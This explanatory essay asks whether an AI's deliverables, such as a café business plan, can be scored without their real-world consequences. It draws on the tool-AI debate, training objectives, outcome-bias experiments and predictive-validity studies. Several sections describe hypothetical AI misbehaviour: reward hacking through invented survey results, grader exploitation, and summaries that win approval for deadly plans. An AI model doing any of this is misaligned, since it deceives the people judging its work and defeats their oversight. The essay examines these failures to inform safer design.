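# Can the quality of an AI's deliverable be defined without its downstream consequences?

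## The question and the terms it needs

A deliverable is a finished output, such as a plan, design, proof or program, that its producer hands to someone else, who decides what to do with it. Some proposals for safer artificial intelligence would limit AI systems to producing deliverables. People would judge these outputs, and nothing further would happen unless a person chose to act. Such proposals need to define a good deliverable, because training an AI system requires some way of telling better outputs from worse ones.

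Suppose someone who wants to open a café asks an AI system for a business plan. The system returns a document with a location, a menu, prices, a staffing rota, a budget and a sales forecast. A reader can see that the budget adds up, that the plan covers the licences the city requires, and that a bank's lending officer could follow it. But the owner wants a café that stays in business, and a plan with all these merits will not give her one if it puts the café on a street with no passing trade. On a natural definition, a good plan is one that would work, so its quality depends on customers, landlords and competitors who have never seen it. An AI system that learns to write good plans might then seem to be learning to produce effects in the world, which restricting it to documents was meant to prevent.

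### Reporting and acting

The restriction is best known as "tool AI". Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, ignore it, or change the settings and look again.

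Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed body of data. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, its likely intermediate outcomes, and which other actions also score well on P. In the café case, P might be forecast profit. An agent would sign the lease and hire the staff, while a tool would show the owner a plan, the reasoning behind the forecast and a few alternatives.

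Karnofsky argued that in most software, programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, so they can replace "execute" with "report". He held that neither step of the tool version tells the software to maximise anything, so users have no reason to expect it to present its results deceptively. A very capable AI running in this mode would be extremely useful and, in his view, much safer than an agent.

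Karnofsky had sketched the idea a year earlier in an exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn. The two-line program in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) computes the predicted result of a hypothetical action and prints it. Tallinn doubted that anyone could easily define a class of AI systems without goals, since a question-answering system may have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true. Karnofsky granted that his machine would be enormously dangerous in another way, because it would help its user get whatever they wanted.

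Whether a system reports or acts is separate from what its designers score it on. An output-directed objective depends only on properties of the output, while a world-directed objective depends on what happens in the world because of the output. Let x be the deliverable and W(x) be what happens after the system hands it over. An output-directed score has the form f(x), which anyone with the document can compute. A world-directed score has the form g(W(x)), which nobody can compute until they see what happens. For the café plan, "the budget balances" is an output-directed objective, and "the café makes a profit" is a world-directed one.

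*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, contains an example that helps to show why the words "because of the output" matter. Researchers train a system on a large set of chemical structures, each labelled by whether it turned out to be a useful drug in humans. They then ask it to classify new structures, and doctors run the trials. The labels record events in patients, but the trials that produced them ended before training began, so the classifier cannot alter them and its score is still of the form f(x). If the researchers instead rewarded the system each time doctors ran a trial on its advice and the trial succeeded, its outputs would influence what the doctors did, and that would determine its score. The system could then gain by steering doctors towards trials that are easy to pass.

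### Three questions about one plan

People who argue about the café plan can easily confuse three questions: what makes the plan good, how a judge determines whether it is good, and what training pushed the system towards when it learned to write such plans. A judge here is the person, model or test that scores a deliverable.

The obvious way to judge a plan is by its consequences. The online reference site Arbital gives the example of an air conditioner, which someone selected from all possible arrangements of metal because running it produces cold air. Plans seem to be selected for their effects too. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong's reply to Karnofsky, observed that a designer can try to score plans without reference to consequences, but that it is then harder to specify what a good plan is, because expected consequences are such a natural measure.

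Evidence is what a judge uses to find out how good a deliverable is. The café owner cannot see next year's customers, but she can read the plan, compare it with cafés she knows and ask an accountant, or she can open the café and track its sales. Two plans may look equally sound to every reader on the day they arrive even though one would fail.

Training pushed the system towards whatever scored well, and the scores need not match either the owner's idea of a good plan or the best available evidence about it. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, describes a common set-up in which an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" evaluates them. In his example, the designers want a plan that yields many diamonds, so they train the actor to propose plans that the grader predicts will do so. If the training works, the actor learns to find plans that the grader rates highly, which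 differ from the plans that yield diamonds wherever the grader makes mistakes.

The standard for a good café plan, the way it is judged and the target of training can therefore all differ. The plan is good if the café would prosper, but a lending officer judges it by reading it over lunch, and training pushed the system towards whatever lending officers rate highly.

The meaning of "good" should be kept separate from the score used in training. Even if a good plan is one that would succeed, training a system to write good plans doesn't necessarily train it to bring about success, because the trainers may have used a score that doesn't depend on real-world outcomes. Conversely, a system that only writes documents can still be trained towards effects in the world. For example, an advertising model that is rewarded for each sale produces only text, but its training pushes it towards making sales.

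### Ways of scoring the plan

Trainers have several kinds of score to choose from.

- Conformance scoring checks a deliverable against a written specification. The café plan does well if it contains every section in the bank's template and the budget balances.
- Approval is the judge's rating of a deliverable or action before the judge has seen its effects, and it may include a forecast of them. An experienced café owner reads the plan and gives it a mark.
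- Predicted-outcome scoring uses the effects that a judge or model forecasts. A model of the local market takes in the plan and estimates the café's profit, and that estimate is the score.
- Realised-outcome scoring uses what happened after someone used the deliverable. The owner opens the café, and the plan's score is the profit in her accounts.
- Counterfactual scoring uses what would happen in a stated hypothetical case. The plan's score is the profit the café would make if a competent owner carried the plan out to the letter, whether or not anyone ever does.

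Conformance scoring is clearly output-directed and realised-outcome scoring is world-directed, but predicted-outcome scoring is harder to classify. The market model computes its estimate from the document before anything has happened, so the score is a function of x alone. But the score is an estimate of g(W(x)), and it gets closer to that value as the model improves. One of the main disputes is whether a system trained on such estimates is optimizing the world. Some writers hold that searching for plans that work is dangerous in itself, whoever carries them out.

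Approval overlaps with predicted-outcome scoring, since the experienced owner will think about profit as she reads the plan. But she may also mark it down because she cannot follow it or because it would have the café underpay its staff, and a profit estimate would not include either objection.

Counterfactual scoring depends on which hypothetical the designer has in mind. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the tool argument, pointed out that Karnofsky's prediction step doesn't specify one. It could forecast what happens if humans implement the action, or what happens if this computation outputs the action. For the café, the first forecast is of how the business does if the owner follows the plan. The second is of what happens once she has this particular document, so the document's power to persuade her counts towards its score.

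### How a score shapes a system

In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions and receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that lead to high reward more likely. An action can be a move in a game, a paragraph or a whole document. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the expected sum of the rewards from that step onwards, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …. If the café system writes a market survey and then the plan, and only the plan earns a reward, the survey still gets credit for its contribution to the plan's score. None of this requires the system to think ahead. As Arbital points out, a system that learns the video game Pong may have no model of what happens when the paddle moves. It may simply repeat what won before, but in a sense it still makes those moves because they win.

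Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. Each scoring rule can be hacked in its own way. If the score is an experienced owner's approval, the system can invent survey results that she has no time to check. If the score is the cash the café takes in its opening months, the plan can have the owner sell gift vouchers at a steep discount, which brings in cash early but leaves her to honour the vouchers later.

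Myopic training reinforces each action only by its own immediate score. In the notation above, the algorithm uses r₁ and leaves out later rewards. A slanted market survey then gets the judge's score for the survey itself, with no credit for the brilliant-looking plan it makes possible. If the system writes the survey and the plan in a single step, the restriction rules out less. It still removes any credit for what comes later, such as a follow-up commission from a pleased owner.

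The word "myopic" describes only the training algorithm; the judge can look as far ahead as she likes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deliberately combine short-sighted optimization with far-sighted reward. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), co-author David Lindner agreed with the host's account of the method, in which the system receives at each step a reward for how well it concretely did at the task, plus a reward for how much sense the action makes in the long term according to humans. Lindner added that the task reward is often zero for intermediate steps, because they have not achieved the outcome yet. The reward for those steps therefore comes almost entirely from human approval.

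### Why safety turns on what training rewards

If the owner has a poor idea of what makes a plan good, or her judge misreads one, she may lose her savings. People have long experience of this kind of harm from advisers who are wrong. The case for tool AI rests on a different claim, that nothing pushes the process that produces the report toward misleading the user. This is plausible for a route planner, where a programmer wrote the display step by hand. It is much less secure when training also shapes the report, because the report's wording then affects the score.

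Armstrong pressed this point in his reply to Karnofsky, arguing that people can assess a complicated plan only through the summary they receive, so nearly everything depends on the criterion for a good summary. Suppose the criterion is that humans in the future would agree the summary was good. A plan to kill everyone, described as "cure all humans", could then rank first, and so could a plan that alters people's minds until they agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, made a more general version of the complaint in the comments on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He argued that "tool" and "agent" are English labels and that a badly specified system goes wrong in much the same way under either, though he did not deny that the two might differ somewhat in safety.

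Inspecting a deliverable will not always reveal what training rewarded. Suppose one system learned from the approval of experienced café owners and another from how much money its readers went on to borrow. Both could give a client the same café plan, word for word, and the plan would be equally good in either case. The systems would differ when a client ought not to open a café at all. Experienced owners would give a high mark to a document that told her so, but it would score zero on the borrowing measure.

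## What it means to call a deliverable good

### A good what?

We have to know what kind of thing a deliverable is before we can say whether it is good. The British philosopher Peter Geach made this point about the word "good" in his 1956 paper *Good and Evil*, which distinguishes two kinds of adjective. Calling something a "red car" states two separate facts, that it is red and that it is a car. One person could see that a distant object is red while a sharper-sighted but colour-blind friend sees that it is a car, and together they would know that it is a red car. They could not establish that something is a good car in this way, because a thing can only be good as a particular kind of thing, such as a car, a knife or a stomach.

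Geach compared "good" with "the square of". That phrase has one meaning, and each number has exactly one square, even though no single multiplier turns every number into its square. Similarly, good knives and good stomachs need not share any feature, but anyone who understands what a knife is can work out what would make one good. Geach also held that someone who does not know that hygrometers are for measuring humidity does not really know what "hygrometer" means, and so does not know what "good hygrometer" means either.

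As with a hygrometer, anyone who asks for a good business plan, bridge design or drug candidate is already assuming a purpose for it.

Geach was arguing in part against Oxford philosophers who thought that to call a book good is mainly to recommend it. He replied that someone who understood cricket but cared nothing for it could describe a good batting wicket. He also said that calling a man's eye or stomach good has nothing to do with the tastes of a panel of experts. If he is right, approval does not make a deliverable good, and a judge who gives the café plan a high mark is making a claim about the plan that may be wrong.

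Geach's account leaves open whether anyone should use a good deliverable. We can call a man a good burglar without commending him, he pointed out, and the same goes for a good plan for a burglary. His critics object that a person may call a nuclear missile bad while admitting that it is an excellent missile. "Bad" then seems to stand alone, which Geach said it never does. On either view, a good plan is not always one that someone should carry out.

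### Four accounts of quality

Geach's argument shows that the standard comes from the kind of thing, but not what the standard is. Business scholars have tried to supply one for manufactured goods. Garvin (1984), in *What Does “Product Quality” Really Mean?*, reviewed work from philosophy, economics, marketing and operations management, and sorted the definitions he found into five approaches. *Definitions of Quality*, a page on a University of Massachusetts Lowell faculty site, has a short gloss on each:

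- transcendent: excellence
- product-based: quantities of product attributes
- user-based: fitness for intended use
- manufacturing-based: conformance to specifications
- value-based: quality in relation to price

"Excellence" gives a judge nothing to check, and we must decide what quality is before we can weigh it against price. The other three approaches apply to deliverables. On a features account, a café plan is good because of what it contains, such as a detailed budget. On a conformity account, it is good to the degree that it meets a written specification. On a fitness account, it is good if it serves the purpose of the person who will use it, in her circumstances.

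Another account treats quality as a disposition, a tendency that a thing has whether or not anything triggers it. A wine glass is fragile even if it never leaves its padded box, because it would break if someone dropped it on a stone floor. On this account, a plan is good if it would tend to produce a certain result under stated conditions, even if no one carries it out. Disposition and fitness often go together, but not always. A loose translation of a contract may reliably give readers the gist and still be unfit for a court that needs the exact terms.

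In practice people mix these accounts, as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) does in ISO 9000, its vocabulary of quality management. The current edition (ISO, 2026) lists "quality" among its terms related to requirements and defines quality control as the part of quality management that focuses on meeting quality requirements, which is close to the conformity account. But it also defines "good practice" as a method that people have shown to work and to produce the best results. The previous edition, from 2015, included effects more explicitly. It tied the quality of products and services to customers' satisfaction and to the intended and unintended impact on others with a stake in them, according to the wording shown in a marked-up copy of ISO's *Quality management* (2026).

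### Five deliverables

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written in a formal language, and a program checks that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Correctness here is just conformity to those rules, which is a feature of the text. The formal statement may fail to express the theorem a mathematician had in mind, but that is a mismatch of meaning and doesn't depend on any later event. A bug could make the checker accept an invalid proof, so the proof's quality can't be defined as a disposition to make the checker print "accepted".

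The quality of a translation depends partly on its fidelity to the source text. A bilingual reader can compare a translated medicine leaflet with the original and find a wrong dose, which is wrong whatever happens to the patient who reads it. Consequences matter when the translator must choose between accurate versions. A literal rendering of an advertising slogan may be correct and still useless to a client who wants people to buy the product. The better version is the one more fit for its use, and a slogan is used to influence readers.

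A bridge design is good if a builder could use it to make a bridge that would carry its traffic safely. This standard refers to effects, and no list of features of the drawings would mean the same thing. But a design can be good even if the bridge is never built. An engineer can calculate the stresses from the drawings, the strength of the steel and a survey of the ground, and a design that loses a competition can be as sound as the winner. The disposition account fits this case well because physics and the materials largely determine how the bridge would behave.

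A drug candidate also has a disposition, but it is much harder to discover. Chemists can describe the molecule completely and check that it meets a specification, which might require it to bind to the target protein, dissolve in water and not kill cultured cells. A molecule can meet the whole specification and still do nothing for patients. When developers call a candidate good, they ultimately mean that it would help patients at a dose they can tolerate. Whether it would do so depends on its structure and on human biology, both of which exist before anyone takes it. The definition therefore refers to the effects the molecule would have, even if no one has taken it yet.

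A business plan's disposition to succeed depends much less on the document itself. Whether the café would prosper depends on customers, landlords and rivals, who can respond to it in ways that steel cannot respond to a load. The café across the road may cut its prices the week the new one opens. Saying that the plan "would work" therefore means little unless we specify who carries it out, where, and what everyone else does.

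If a deliverable's purpose is to affect something outside it, its quality can't be defined without its consequences. Whether a translation has such a purpose depends on the job, but nobody can explain what a bridge, a drug or a café is for without mentioning an outside effect.

### The same plan in two towns

Suppose two people order café plans and receive identical documents. One lives in a growing town and the other in a town that has lost its main employer. The planned café needs 120 customers a day to cover its costs. It would probably get 150 in the growing town and 80 in the other, so the same plan is good for the first person and bad for the second.

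The text is the same in both places, so the features account cannot separate the two cases. Conformity to the bank's template cannot separate them either, unless the template has an item about the town. A score that reflects this difference must depend on both the document, x, and the circumstances in which someone would use the plan, c, so it needs a form something like q(x, c) rather than f(x).

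A judge can need c without needing to know the consequences. The population figures exist before anyone hands over the plan, and handing it over does not change them. A judge can look them up, much as a bilingual reader looks at the original text. A system scored against last year's census would therefore get no credit for changing the town.

The planner could also write the circumstances into the document, for instance by stating that the plan assumes a growing town of 20,000 people. The copy in the dying town would then contain a false assumption, which an ordinary fact-check would find. This works only for circumstances the planner thinks to list. But population is worth listing only because it affects how many people would visit, so the planner still has to consider effects when choosing what to write down.

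The case is harder if the two towns look alike when the plans arrive, but the directors of the largest employer in one town have privately decided to close their factory. The plan then suits only one town, and no planner or reader could have known which. "A good plan for this town" can therefore mean that the plan suits the town as it really is, or that it suits the town as far as anyone could tell.

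### A lucky plan and an unlucky one

Suppose two owners open cafés in the same town with different plans. The careful plan has an 80% chance of making £50,000 over three years and a 20% chance of losing £20,000. The reckless plan depends on a celebrity visiting in the opening week. It has a 5% chance of making £400,000 and a 95% chance of losing £60,000. The celebrity visits, and the reckless owner makes £400,000. Roadworks close the street outside the other café, and the careful owner loses £20,000.

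Realised success is the result that actually occurred, g(W(x)) in the notation for world-directed scores. It is £400,000 for the reckless plan and −£20,000 for the careful one. Expected success is the average over all the results that could have occurred, with each result weighted by its probability:

E[g(W(x))] = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + …

The careful plan has an expected profit of 0.8 × £50,000 − 0.2 × £20,000 = £36,000, and the reckless plan has one of 0.05 × £400,000 − 0.95 × £60,000 = −£37,000. An owner who wants to make money and has to choose in advance therefore has good reason to pick the careful plan, whatever happens later.

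Expected success still measures consequences, but possible ones. It also depends on whose probabilities we use. Someone who knew about the roadworks would have calculated a lower figure for the careful plan. For judging a decision, the usual choice is probabilities based on what the decision-maker knew at the time. The psychologist Jonathan Baron and the decision researcher John Hershey defended this view in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), where they held that information that becomes available only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality.

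This principle suits plans better than drugs. A plan is a proposed course of action, so people can judge it as they would judge a decision. Patients care only whether a drug works, so if a candidate fails in a well-run trial, that is strong evidence that it was never a good drug, even if the decision to test it was sensible.

### Outcome bias

People find it hard to separate expected success from realised success, even when they know the odds. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated this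 decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man died.

Baron and Hershey asked students to rate the quality of the thinking in seven matched pairs of cases. The thinking was the same in both versions of a case, but one version ended in success and the other in failure. A good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 on average. The students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of comparisons and the unsuccessful version higher in 9.3%, and gave equal ratings in the rest. When the last eight students were asked whether outcomes should count, seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had also shown a bias toward good outcomes.

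A bad outcome may bias people's judgment of a decision by drawing their attention to the arguments against it. Baron and Hershey tested this in a second experiment, in which 41 students also rated the importance of arguments for and against each choice. The outcome shifted these ratings when a physician had decided on surgery, but not when the patient had decided or when the decision concerned a diagnostic test. The bias appeared in all three groups of cases, so attention can explain only part of it.

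Readers of a medical case may also suspect that the physician knew something extra. The third experiment reduced this worry by using gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one of them, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Their ratings also varied when he took the $200, from 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost to 9.3 if they learned that it would have won.

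In their fourth experiment, with 29 students, Baron and Hershey analysed only the responses of those who said the outcome should not affect their ratings. A good outcome still raised the rating of the decision by 2.90 points on the same 60-point range. It also raised the physician's rated competence by 3.41 points on a scale from 0 to 100, even though other hospital staff carried out every procedure.

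In the earlier experiments each student saw both versions of a case, which might have hinted that the outcome mattered. In the fifth, each of 111 students saw only one outcome. They imagined that another student was choosing which of two decks to draw from for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In some versions the other student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let this person choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. But switching made more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck is short of red ones, so the students showed less confidence in the person who had made the better decision.

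The samples were small and made up entirely of students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment online with 692 people, following a preregistered plan. They found that a decision's outcome affected how people evaluated its quality.

Outcomes can still be useful evidence of quality. Baron and Hershey told their students everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, but judges can rarely count on having that information. A judge who does not know what a planner knew can learn something from a failure. Baron and Hershey added that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. Repeated outcomes also help, as when an owner who has opened many cafés learns which kinds of plan succeed. One café's profit is weak evidence of whether its plan was careful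 or lucky, but the profits of several hundred cafés in different towns are much stronger evidence because good and bad luck tend to cancel out.

### What an inspector checks, and why

Someone who wants to keep consequences out of the scoring can reply to all this simply by writing a specification. A city could require that a footbridge sag no more than five centimetres under a stated load. An inspector can then check the design from the drawings and calculations, without forecasting how the bridge will fare or waiting for someone to build it.

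The reply is correct that the inspector can check the bridge against the specification without considering consequences, but consequences are still the reason for the limit. If the architect asks why it is five centimetres, the city's engineers will describe what happens to bridges that sag further, such as cracks in the deck or frightened pedestrians. ISO's vocabulary covers both, since quality control concerns requirements and good practice concerns results. People can justify the rules without appealing to effects only in cases like the proof, because the rules of logic exist to lead from true statements to other true statements.

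A score can be designed with consequences in mind without being world-directed. A new design cannot change the records of old bridges that the engineers drew on, just as the drug classifier could not change its labels. But if the city revises the limit each year based on how the latest bridges fared, and developers keep training the same design system on the revised rules, the effects of the system's earlier designs would influence its later scores, though slowly and through the city's engineers.

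A specification also covers only what its writers thought of. Suppose a bank requires every café plan to show six months' running costs in the owner's account, because it expects new cafés to lose money at first. A plan could meet this requirement by having the owner borrow the money for a day. An inspector who only compares the plan with the requirement would pass it, while a lending officer who knew the reason for the rule would reject it. To do so, she would have to consider what happens to the café after the loan is repaid, which means using her own forecast as well as the specification. How well meeting a specification predicts good results in practice is an empirical question.

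Sometimes an inspector cannot even tell whether an output conforms to requirements by looking at it. ISO notes that people often use the term "special process" when they cannot readily or economically validate that the output conforms. Welding is an example, because fully testing a weld's strength may destroy it. Manufacturers instead check how the welder worked, assuming that this way of working produces strong welds.

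### Leaving consequences out of the meaning or out of the score

Saying that quality can be "defined without reference to consequences" can be a claim about what "good" means or about the rule for computing a score. The claim about meaning holds for the correctness of a proof and the accuracy of a translation. It fails for bridge designs, drug candidates and business plans, since a person who ignored every possible effect of a drug would not be talking about whether it is a good drug. Even in these cases, the meaning of "good" need not include actual outcomes. A bridge design can be good even if nobody builds it, and the careful café plan was the better bet even though it lost money.

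If the claim is about the scoring rule, it can hold for all five deliverables. Designers can choose a rule that uses only the document, or the document and facts settled before anyone read it, so that nothing the deliverable causes affects its score. They will usually choose a rule because they expect high-scoring deliverables to turn out well, but they may be wrong. The café owner's plan can meet every item in the bank's template, and her café in the dying town will probably still close.

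## How well judged quality predicts results

A bank that rejects café plans with unbalanced budgets expects the plans it accepts to do better. Researchers can test expectations like this by scoring deliverables before people use them and later comparing the scores with the results. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, study the strength of this link in drug research and call it predictive validity. They define it as how closely a ranking of candidates on an early measure would match their ranking on a later, more definitive one if the samples were very large. They express it as a correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the two measures rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

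Predictive validity differs from reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree. Two lending officers may always agree on a plan's mark and still be wrong about which cafés will survive.

### Business plans

In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone followed entrants to YouWiN!, a Nigerian business plan competition for people aged 40 or younger. The organisers screened 23,844 applications in 2011 and offered 6,000 applicants a four-day course. Afterwards, 4,517 people submitted full plans, which averaged 13,000 words plus financial spreadsheets. The Enterprise Development Center, a sister unit of Lagos Business School, and the Nigerian office of the accounting firm PwC each chose ten judges with local business expertise. The judges usually spent 30 to 45 minutes on each anonymised plan, marking it on ten criteria, including their overall view of the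 firm's chance of success. The 1,200 winners received grants averaging almost $50,000.

Three years later, a survey found out whether 2,128 of the 2,492 firms in the sample were operating and how many people they employed. Because the grants helped firms, McKenzie and Sansone analysed winners and non-winners separately. Among the non-winners, the judges' marks had no statistically significant relationship with survival, employment, sales or profits, and firms with higher marks had a slight tendency to do worse. Among the winners, the marks did not predict survival, sales or profits either. Winners with higher marks did employ more people, but they had also received larger grants, and the link was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for grant size.

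The judges' marks varied widely, from 2 to 73 out of 100 among non-winners in the sample and from 30 to 91 among winners. A separate team re-marked 204 plans, and its average was within 0.4 points of the original. This suggests that the two teams were about equally strict, but they could still have ranked the plans differently.

A weak correlation between judged quality and profits doesn't prove that the judges misread the plans, because luck also affects profits. Suppose differences in the plans' expected profits account for a tenth of the variance in actual profits, and luck accounts for the rest. Even if a judge knew every plan's expected profit exactly, the correlation between those expected profits and the actual ones would be only √0.1, or about 0.32.

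But luck cannot be the whole explanation, because some other predictors did better than the judges. Making the same guess about every non-winning firm would have predicted survival correctly 58.8% of the time, and using the judges' marks was no more accurate. A model that used only the owner's score on the Raven test, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, was right 67.1% of the time. The owners took this test after the competition, and McKenzie and Sansone assumed that the owners' ability had not changed. Three machine-learning methods that could use 566 facts about the applicants and their firms were right 60.2% to 66.2% of the time. So some of the useful information was about the person carrying out the plan, and a judge reading an anonymised document could not see much of it. The machine-learning methods did not have the text of the plans, so the study does not show what a better reader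 could have learned from that text.

One of the ten criteria, the owner's "ability to manage", was more informative. Marks for it predicted all four outcomes among non-winners but none among winners. The judges' overall rating of a firm's chance of success predicted none of the outcomes in either group, except that winners with higher ratings tended to make lower profits.

An investor might care only about finding the best firms. Picking firms at random would find about 10% of those that end up in the top tenth. Picking the firms with the highest marks found 13% to 16%, and the other methods typically found around 20%. These figures come from test groups of about 210 firms each, and the margins of error overlap.

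All of these firms had already passed a first screening, and it may be easier to spot an applicant who will certainly fail than to choose among the rest. McKenzie and Sansone looked for this among the submitted plans, but the firms whose plans got the lowest marks did not do noticeably worse. They also cite a smaller study in Ghana in which judges' scores had some predictive power. The Nigerian result is therefore strong evidence about one large competition, but it does not show that nobody can learn anything from a business plan.

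### Research ideas

A research proposal is also a plan, and people can carry it out under more controlled conditions than a business plan. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas in natural language processing, the study of how to get computers to handle human language. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Expert reviewers had scored the written ideas in an earlier study.

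Each researcher received a random idea from the topics they preferred. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average carrying out the idea, then wrote a paper of at least four pages. A group of 58 reviewers, who did not know whether a human or an AI had come up with each idea, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. The average scores out of 10 before and after the work were:

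| Ideas and measure | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas beforehand, but their scores then fell significantly more. They finished below the human ideas, though this final difference could be due to chance when each idea counts as one data point.

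A judge choosing between proposals also needs to know whether the better-rated ones within each group turned out better. For effectiveness, the correlation between scores before and after the work was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For the overall score, it was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. AI ideas that reviewers rated as more exciting before the work tended to be rated as less exciting afterwards, with a correlation of −0.32. With so few ideas, a correlation would need to be above roughly 0.4 to stand out clearly from chance, so the data are compatible with either no predictive validity or a modest amount.

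The written reviews help explain why the scores changed. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the experiments would succeed. One called the result "pretty hard to predict" and said the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments worked. Once there were results, reviewers could see that a method barely improved on a simpler one, or that it was expensive to run. They also noticed flaws that were already in the proposals, such as missing comparisons with existing methods.

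Some of the AI proposals also called for impractical work. One reviewer was excited by a plan to have native speakers of several languages judge a system's output, but the researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead to save time and money. Six AI ideas had a planned human evaluation replaced in this way. When Si and colleagues excluded these six, scores still fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist, which a reviewer could have discovered by looking for it.

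Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the drop in the AI ideas' scores may not carry over to newer models. The weak correlations among human ideas do not depend on the model. All the ideas were about prompting language models. The final scores were still reviewers' opinions, so the study shows how judgments changed when people saw experimental results, but it did not measure whether anyone later found the research useful.

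### Two drugs that passed the wrong test

After a heart attack, some patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (CAST) tested whether suppressing these beats would help patients live longer. According to the Heart Rhythm Society's page on the trial, the investigators included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned each patient to an active drug or a placebo.

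NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The investigators had already stopped giving these two drugs because of the excess deaths. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they then tested a third drug, moricizine, in a follow-up trial.

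If a specification had required only that a drug suppress extra beats, both drugs would have met it for every patient in this part of the trial. Even a perfectly accurate measurement of suppression could mislead anyone who used it to predict survival. A single trial cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that a drug can improve the sign doctors measure while worsening the outcome they care about.

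### A better screen or more compounds

Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why drug research had become so much less efficient. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Yet during the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year.

In their model, each candidate has a screening score, Y, and a true clinical value, R. Both follow the usual bell curve, and the correlation between them, ρ, is the screen's predictive validity. A candidate passes if its score reaches a threshold yₜ, and it is a good drug if its clinical value reaches another threshold rₜ. The share of passing candidates that are good is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

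PPV = P(Y ≥ yₜ and R ≥ rₜ) / P(Y ≥ yₜ)

A laboratory that tests more compounds can set yₜ higher and still have enough candidates left. Scannell and Bosley found that across much of the range they studied, changing ρ by 0.1 affected PPV more than testing ten times as many compounds. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 small, if they could measure it at all.

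We can see this by putting numbers into their model. Suppose one compound in a hundred would work in patients, and a laboratory sends its ten highest-scoring compounds to clinical trials. The table shows roughly how many of the ten would work.

| Correlation with clinical value | Best 10 of 10,000 | Best 10 of 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 9.3 | 10.0 |

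A laboratory whose screen has a correlation of 0.5 can expect 2.3 working drugs from 10,000 compounds. If it switches to a faster screen with a correlation of 0.4, it can expect only 2.1, even after testing 100,000. With a correlation of 0.1, testing the extra 90,000 compounds yields almost no additional working drugs.

Adding more checks can help, but using one better check often helps more. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, finding one good candidate requires testing 14 with a single screen that has a correlation of 0.9. It requires testing 70 with three screens in a row if their correlations with each other and with the clinical value are all 0.6. A second screen can even lower PPV if it mostly agrees with the first but correlates weakly with patient outcomes. The same problem could arise if a second lending officer with the same training and template read the café plan. Checks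 that measure different things are more informative together, though fewer candidates will pass all of them.

This is a mathematical argument about how screening works. Scannell and Bosley did not measure the predictive validity of the industry's screens over time, but they hypothesize that it has declined. They suggest that the best screens tend to lead to good treatments, after which researchers have less reason to keep working on the diseases those treatments address and are left with diseases for which the screens are worse.

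### Why selecting harder widens the gap

A deliverable can score high because it is good or because the judge overrated it. A judge who picks the highest-scoring plan out of many therefore tends to pick one she has overrated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

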